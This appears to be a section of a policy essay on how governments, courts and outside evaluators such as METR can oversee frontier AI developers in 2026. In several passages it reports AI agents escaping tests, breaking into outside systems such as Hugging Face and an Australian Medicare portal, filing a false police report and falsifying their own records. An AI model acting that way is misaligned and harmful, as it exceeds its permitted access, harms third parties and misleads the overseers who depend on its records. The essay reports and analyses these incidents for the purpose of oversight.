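Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before American technology goes abroad, usually on grounds of national security. The law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that sells a model over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreigners, so a restriction on foreign access can in effect shut the model off for everyone.

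Accountability is weak at each step of this process. When officials give "national security" as their reason, engineers don't learn which safeguard failed or what would fix it. Officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without hearing from it first. Congress also exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Lin used to strike down the supply-chain designation. A company can still sue on constitutional grounds, but not simply on the grounds that officials acted without good reason.

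Courts may also be too slow. After Anthropic sued on 9 March over the designations, the California court suspended one within three weeks. The Washington court took four weeks to refuse an emergency request to suspend the other. At that speed, an 18-day order can end before a judge makes any ruling.

The Commerce Department had used the same body of law earlier, in April 2025, to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. That August the government agreed to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. It did not have to explain whether the danger had shrunk in those four months or whether it was accepting the danger in exchange for money.

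The June order is good evidence against one part of the argument that existential-risk claims put institutions beyond correction. A government took a frontier developer's newest product off the market within days, and the company complied, even though its leaders may trust nobody else with the technology. But correcting a company, unlike stopping it, requires someone to find the error. The order may have been wise, but to Anthropic's customers it would have looked much the same as an arbitrary one.

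### Publishing, answering and stopping

Officials improvised both of these measures from laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Governments also have more regular powers over AI developers. Some require a company to publish the kinds of information specified in law, some require it to answer questions an official chooses, and a few let an official stop what the company is doing.

| Power | Must the company publish? | Must it answer? | Can officials stop it? | Use so far |
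|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of its training data | Yes, and allow tests | Yes, by restricting or recalling a model | Questions |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | It must report serious incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | It must report serious incidents | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
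| Federal Trade Commission | No | Yes | Through a court or a settlement | Subpoenas in October 2026 |
| Congress | No | Yes, to a committee with subpoena power | Only by passing a law | A Senate inquiry since September 2026 |
| Export controls | No | When it applies for a licence | Yes | Fable 5 |

The European Union has the fullest set of checks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and have them restricted or recalled. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

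So far the Office has used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. It sent the first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about security, outside testing and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that the companies had filed the incident reports the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission now wants to know how many incidents there were and which happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre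 incidentes com IA* (2026).

Virkkunen added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents have been doing, which limits how useful any duty to answer can be. Anthropic did not know that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems in three cases until it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of what had happened at OpenAI. If the Commission had asked about such break-ins before that review, Anthropic would have unknowingly given a wrong answer.

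The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that it applies. A Commission official argued that it can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market. OpenAI's case is more complicated because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. If the specialists are right, the EU's strongest powers begin only after the research and testing stage, where the worst known failures have occurred.

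California's SB 53 relies mostly on publication. In addition to safety frameworks, it requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Under the law's narrow definition, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face breach would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, because some of the agents had falsified their records. The public may never learn how a company interprets such clauses, because the reports are confidential and the state will publish only anonymised summaries.

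California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes. The attorney general also has to prove that the company broke the law, not that its model was dangerous.

In 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Both states can therefore punish a company for hiding a model's dangers, but these laws don't let them punish it for releasing a dangerous model if it has disclosed the dangers.

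American consumer law is older and in some ways stronger. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without deciding whether AI threatens humanity. It confirmed an investigation of AI developers on 30 September and sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI two weeks later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency plans to question top executives and wants marketing materials and records of incidents and safeguards. With those documents, FTC staff could compare what a company told customers about a safeguard with what its engineers knew.

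The Federal Trade Commission can also ban a company from using a technology. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House task force that Engadget describes as more interested in American leadership in AI than in regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, since it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

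Congress has done less, though Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. A committee can demand documents and publish what it finds, as the Church Committee did, but it cannot order a developer to change its practices. That would take a new law, and several have been proposed. Members would have public support for one, since 64% of American adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

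Australia opened its inquiry after an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The break-in became public in September. Australia has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models, but it runs the portal and so has records that OpenAI doesn't control, much as Japanese scientists had the ash from the Bravo test. If OpenAI's account were incomplete, Australian investigators would have a good chance of noticing. American victims have similar evidence. The plaintiffs in a November lawsuit list an attempt on a university library in New Mexico, a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and the bypassing of a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

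### Why the White House Accord is weaker than law

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks SB 53. No court can enforce the promises in the accord, so a company that breaks them risks only Trump's displeasure. Any signatory can also drop the promises, and developers that didn't sign have no obligations under the accord. Trump soon announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI matters and consult consumers and public interest groups, but its officials cannot enforce promises that no law makes binding.

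Trump's displeasure has real consequences, as Anthropic learned in February. That may make the companies keep their word, but it is bad oversight because a president can punish or excuse a company based on whether it has criticised or praised him, regardless of whether it has kept its safety promises. A statute would limit the reasons he could act on, and a company could appeal.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive, and a listed company's shareholders might sue. A company can avoid both risks by saying less about its controls in public.

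### Suing over a disaster that has not happened

On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a state court in San Francisco. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, which is more than any of these regulators has attempted. Four of the companies were already facing a suit, filed by subscribers in September, over an alleged agreement to slow down.

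Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs add that the companies, unfortunately, "are not wrong" about these risks.

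Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's statements against it, so warning of extinction exposes a company to legal risk. Anyone who thinks executives exaggerate the danger to impress investors has to account for that risk. But forecasting a harm doesn't prove that it will happen, and Amodei's 25% also covers many bad futures short of extinction, none of which he can observe.

The defendants could most easily reply that the danger is too speculative for a court to act on, but Amodei and Altman would then have to explain why they tell the public otherwise. None of the companies had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

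Before an American federal court considers the merits of a case, the plaintiffs have to show that they are entitled to sue. They need an injury that has happened, is "certainly impending" or is at least a substantial risk. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court threw the case out in 2010 because speculative fear of future harm is not an injury, so the judges did not have to decide whether the physics was sound.

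The non-profits sued in state court under California's Unfair Competition Law, which has a different test for who can sue. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an advocacy group can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to fight the practice. The non-profits may therefore get a hearing on the danger to humanity because they have paid staff to fight it.

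They then have to persuade the judge that an injunction is justified. In Anthropic's case, Lin applied the usual federal test, under which a judge considers whether the injury is irreparable, whether money would be an inadequate remedy, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. California judges weigh similar questions. Extinction is irreparable, so the decision would depend almost entirely on how likely it is and how much an injunction would reduce that likelihood.

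Courts sometimes act before a disaster happens. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste dump in Wilsonville, a village built partly above an old coal mine, and to dig up the waste already buried there. The waste had not yet poisoned anyone, but experts testified that the ground could sink and that the chemicals might leak or explode. The danger was less certain in a 1975 federal appeals case about a mining company that was releasing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior and the air nearby. Nobody could say how likely the fibres were to cause cancer. The court ordered the company to clean up but gave it reasonable time to do so instead of shutting the plant at once.

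Those judges could hear evidence about particular chemicals and fibres that scientists had studied. The closest equivalent for AI is the record of break-ins. If a company's agents have repeatedly broken into other people's computers, they will probably do it again, and courts often order defendants to stop repeating a harm. The record would therefore support an order about how companies test and contain agents. It would give much less support to a ban on all more capable models, because the judge would have to accept a longer and more disputed argument that leads from break-ins to catastrophe.

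A ban would also be hard to administer. Models can improve at mathematics while getting worse at something else, so the judge would need a definition of "more capable" and someone to apply it. The order would leave developers in China free to continue, and the defendants would surely raise this when the court weighed the public interest. California judges can decline to grant relief under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy, which a halt to frontier AI seems likely to do.

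State governments have asked for less. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes a motion by Florida's attorney general to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion, part of a suit he filed in June over harm to children, was still pending in November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October and want to bar it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Florida's request is more workable because a court can appoint an overseer and ask for reports. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model shares human values, so the eight states' condition would in effect ban OpenAI from building self-improving models.

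After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. The company had also just lost control of its agents again, so the motion may have had little to do with the pause.

The non-profits could obtain evidence even if they lose the case. If it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the non-profits' lawyers can demand internal documents and question executives under oath about how likely they think a catastrophe is and what they have done about it. The companies would probably ask the judge to keep much of that evidence sealed.

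## Outside evaluation when the evidence is secret

A judge can read sealed evidence and make both sides explain it. Outside evaluators also see confidential evidence at AI developers, but they work by invitation and have no power to give orders. In 2026, developers admitted more evaluators and gave them material that the companies consider too sensitive to publish.

Some of that material would help attackers, such as the details of an unpatched software flaw, and usually needs to stay secret only until the patch arrives. Other material would help rivals, such as a faster training method, and stays sensitive until competitors work it out for themselves. A developer may keep such a method secret because it fears a reckless race or because it wants to win one, and outsiders can't tell which from a redacted page. They have to trust the company or someone who has seen the full text.

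Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists two things an outside evaluator needs: expertise in testing frontier models, including how those tests go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. She also needs access to whatever might prove the company wrong, because even an independent expert is little use if she sees only flattering data. She has to be free to publish conclusions the company dislikes, and somebody who reads them has to be able to act. Oversight can fail if just one of these is missing. Congress's atomic energy committee lacked independence, and the senators who knew about the telephone records weren't free to publish what they knew.

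Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk, because attackers can then steal a company's secrets from them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models, and in May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators take away, but less reason to limit what they look at on its premises.

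### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The answer matters because AI that helps build better AI could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also examined figures on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, as well as test results for unreleased Anthropic models.

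METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that a computer can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

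The main measurement came from an index that Anthropic uses to combine scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the noise in the scores and assumes that METR chose the right method. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

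The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress. Suppose the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the company's real progress in the earlier period was worth 14 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.4 without any change in the recent models. METR also offered a reading that favours the higher figure, which is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

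METR was more confident in ruling out one possible cause, faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Anthropic's employees believed that AI had sped them up far more than this. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

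Even if the answer of 12 were accurate, the company as a whole could be moving much less than 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the speed of the other half, the work overall would go about 1.85 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12)). That is close to METR's estimate, though nobody has shown that the work at Anthropic divides this way.

The assessment also captured part of the acceleration that outsiders would have missed by studying only released models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had recently published because it included models the company had not yet released.

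### What Anthropic removed

In this case, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the report's findings depended significantly on what was removed.

METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redacted material hard even to describe without revealing what was secret.

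A reader can still learn a good deal from such a report, because the 1.9 estimate, the interval and the alternatives are public and show that the result is sensitive to the method. The bigger question is whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop capabilities from advancing over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work and had no confidence in this conclusion. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, so a reader cannot judge which of METR's successive opinions was right.

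Trusting METR's interpretation of the evidence is harder than trusting that it copied its numbers correctly. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit them together. Honest experts could therefore have reached different conclusions from the same files. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

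Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had explained the problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepted that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she did not want them to have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions as well. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly one. She said the Hugging Face investigation came fairly close to this kind of transparency, because a careful reader could interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

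Outside evaluations can be published with less redaction than this. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from the cases it pointed out, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because a record of how an agent misbehaved is embarrassing but doesn't show competitors how to train models faster.

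### Anthropic's defence

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, answered METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would have been commercially harmful and might have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

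This defence is partly reasonable, since a document that taught every developer to double its speed would be hard to justify on safety grounds. But the argument also protects anything valuable to Anthropic, because whatever speeds up research is profitable for the company as well as dangerous for others to have. The same was true of Fable 5's restriction on building frontier models. Only Anthropic and METR know whether the removed passages contain a roadmap for faster research or something milder.

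Cotra's essay also complicates the defence, since she argues that developers learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Secrecy therefore keeps safety methods from spreading, along with methods that speed up development. A good redaction policy would publish the first kind and withhold the second, and a second evaluator with the same access could check whether Anthropic's did.

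Anthropic deserves some credit for the conclusions it allowed METR to publish. METR found that the company was speeding up just as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the industry to slow down. Investors may have liked this finding more than Amodei's critics did, so it is unclear whether publication hurt the company overall. Still, Anthropic had invited METR to look, and the contract would have let the company remove much of what METR could say about the speed-up.

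### The companion review

On the same day, METR published a second, narrower document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared Anthropic's August risk report with a more detailed private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Companies set such thresholds below the point of danger to give themselves time to prepare.

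METR also objected to how Anthropic had publicly described its progress. In August the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used one of the private report's indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97.

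The public statement was therefore not false, but a reader would have taken it as a firmer "no" than Anthropic's analysts had given in private. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

No outsider could have found this discrepancy without seeing the private report, and it came to light in under three months. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission kept its study of reactor accidents secret for eight years. Outside evaluation worked on this point, even though Thompson considers the company almost immune to correction.

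It is unclear what effect METR's findings had. METR could not make a binding declaration that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides whether its models have reached it. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The share sale went ahead two weeks later. The findings may have contributed to the six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, but he had been calling for a slowdown since September, and no one outside the company can tell how much the findings influenced the decision.

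Cotra went further than her colleagues' review. According to Mowshowitz, she wrote after reading the main assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already. The two judgements are compatible, because the review covered the models of July and she was describing the position in November. They also show how much such judgements depend on a threshold's wording, since a company can conclude "not yet" and an evaluator "plausibly" from the same number.

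California's attorney general could in principle ask whether Anthropic had followed its own framework. He would need to get the evidence that Anthropic removed from the company itself. METR had produced a verdict, but nobody with power over Anthropic was required to read it.

### Moving evaluators in

While the assessment was under way, Anthropic began a separate and more permanent arrangement. In September Amodei had promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and the White House Accord later committed its signatories to independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work. McCandlish stressed that the acceleration study had begun well before this arrangement and was not part of it.

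CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of the access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information only within narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

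These are better terms than METR had for its November assessment, when Anthropic could remove anything non-public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged information and architecture among the categories Anthropic can now remove. If the full list is not much longer, METR could publish much of the kind of evidence it had to leave out in November. If the list also includes training methods, Anthropic's new right to remove material may not be much narrower than the old one.

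Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier answer narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. A reader who hears that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" therefore needs to know which tier those evaluators are in.

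Such terms had been difficult to negotiate. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any limits on access.

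Security specialists disagreed about the arrangement's value. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied, in effect, that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and something would go unreviewed. Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each evaluator. Krell is right about coverage, but the six don't need to read everything if they can choose where to look. Staff also know the evaluators might look at their work, and Anthropic has encouraged staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

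### OpenAI's narrower version

In September Altman matched Amodei's promise of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training.

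Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of all four evaluators but thought the agreements fell well short of the pledge. The agreements are short pilots, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

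| Arrangement | Time and staff | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff | Data and interviews on the speed of research | Its conclusions, but Anthropic can remove anything non-public |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | From October 2026, six staff | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Its findings, minus narrow categories |
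| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months, six staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models and alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can see the logs, it can check them and publish the finding. If it can't, OpenAI can decline to confirm the story, and readers will learn only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over testimony, which is often how outsiders first hear of a problem.

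Three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation objected strongly to the structure, arguing that it would let OpenAI hide what it wanted to hide. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating for access that Altman had already promised, and getting no good answer. Former employees in a dispute with their employer are not neutral witnesses, but outsiders can check their complaint about the terms against what OpenAI and the evaluators published. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, staff who remain may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

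No law required OpenAI to do this, and its first agreements may lead to better ones. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment early in 2027. But the lack of a legal requirement also allowed OpenAI to sign terms in November that differed from what it had promised in September.

### How independent METR is

Developers choose their evaluators, and a company will rarely choose one that it expects to be hostile. METR's independence therefore needs testing as much as its competence does. METR states in *Featured Research*, a summary of its work, that it accepts no payment for risk assessments. It is funded by donations, but developers give it access and free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for use of their models. At Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data, so it probably relied on Claude to help it study Claude's developer. The Hugging Face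 investigation had the same weakness.

METR also has personal ties to Anthropic. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.5 million to the centre. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the foundation's two chief executives, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. The grants came before METR became a separate organisation in December 2023 and don't indicate how its staff treat evidence today, but these ties show how few people fund, run and evaluate this field.

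METR also depends on developers for access, which could make it lenient, but its record suggests otherwise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before, and METR criticised the August report as well. This record covers only one developer over a few months, and it can't show what either side would do if a finding threatened to stop a profitable model.

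Evaluators and developers may also share assumptions. Many people at METR and Anthropic take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously, and a sceptic such as Gruber might see them as fellow believers. If both overrate the danger, neither will correct the other. The evidence here is mildly reassuring. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which surprised Mowshowitz, so its conclusion went against its expectations. Its 2025 experiment with programmers had also embarrassed people who thought AI was already transforming software work. Cotra wants scientists from outside the AI companies to see the evidence, partly because they come from a different community and gain less from going faster. That remedy depends on publication, so heavy redaction weakens it.

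### Bank examiners who acted too late

Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners are there by law. A bank can't choose them, shorten their stay or keep them away from its records, and their agency can order it to change its practices. Examiners have nearly all the powers that METR lacks, and they still failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

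The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and had asked for about $100 billion more by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank.

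Its examiners had seen many of the problems. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had criticised its planning for a loss of deposits in 2021. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but had not delivered it seven months later. The Federal Reserve concluded that examiners had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Staff also described pressure to gather more evidence before they acted.

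American law forces supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above them because accounting rules let it leave out paper losses on bonds it planned to keep. The requirement to act was firm, but it depended on the wrong measurement. A developer's early-warning threshold could fail in the same way if it depended on an index of well-specified tasks and the dangerous progress happened in areas the index didn't cover.

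The bank's rapid growth was also part of the trouble. It had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but its supervisors were still treating it as a smaller and simpler institution. METR's findings suggest that evaluators at Anthropic face a similar problem, since about as much progress now happens during an 11-week assessment as would have happened in 21 weeks at the earlier rate.

Federal rules keep examiners' findings confidential, so depositors could not see the 31 warnings. Publishing them might have forced the bank to act sooner, or it might have started the run earlier. The examiners had the power to act but could not call on public pressure to help them use it. METR is in almost the opposite position, since it can tell the public that a company has a problem but can't make the company fix it.

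### What an audit law adds

Legislators can require developers to let outsiders in. Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to have independent auditors check whether they follow their safety frameworks. A company under such a duty can't promise employee-level access and later provide less, at least for whatever the law lets auditors see.

This kind of audit is limited because the developer writes the framework. An auditor can find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if the framework lets managers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the auditor can confirm that they followed the proper process but cannot call their decision wrong. Cotra argues more broadly that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so outsiders should first investigate the risk and publish the evidence. Standards precise enough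 to audit could then follow.

Two California bills deal more directly with the auditors. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report misconduct by them, and rules against conflicts of interest. A register makes it easier to trace a bad auditor, but joining one doesn't prove that a firm can test a frontier model. The 2025 version of SB 813 went further, proposing that the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. The state could withdraw approval from an organisation that did the job badly. Developers of certified systems would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries.

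That protection gives developers a reason to submit to inspection, but it also makes a lenient certifier more dangerous than no certifier. An injured person could otherwise ask a court to decide whether the developer had been careful, but a certificate issued by mistake could help defeat the claim. If developers can choose among several approved organisations, they have a reason to pick the most lenient. Credit-rating agencies faced the same temptation to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities that the banks wanted to sell.

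Who pays an auditor matters as much as who licenses it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

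A legislature could copy most of this for AI. It could charge developers a fee, let a public body assign auditors at random, and have a second team repeat some of their work. Random assignment would be the hardest part. Gujarat had many people who could measure chimney smoke, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and most of those already work with the developers. METR, for example, has assessed Anthropic and investigated OpenAI, and it now has staff or agreements at both.

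The law would also have to specify who receives the audit. Public companies' financial auditors report to a committee of the board, and investors and the SEC can act on what the auditors publish. An AI auditor could send the full findings to a state official who is allowed to read the secret parts, and publish a redacted version. METR's November reports would then have gone to someone with both the evidence and the power to respond. The official would need staff who could understand the evidence, and a deadline for deciding what to do.

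## Limits that would keep existential-risk powers correctable

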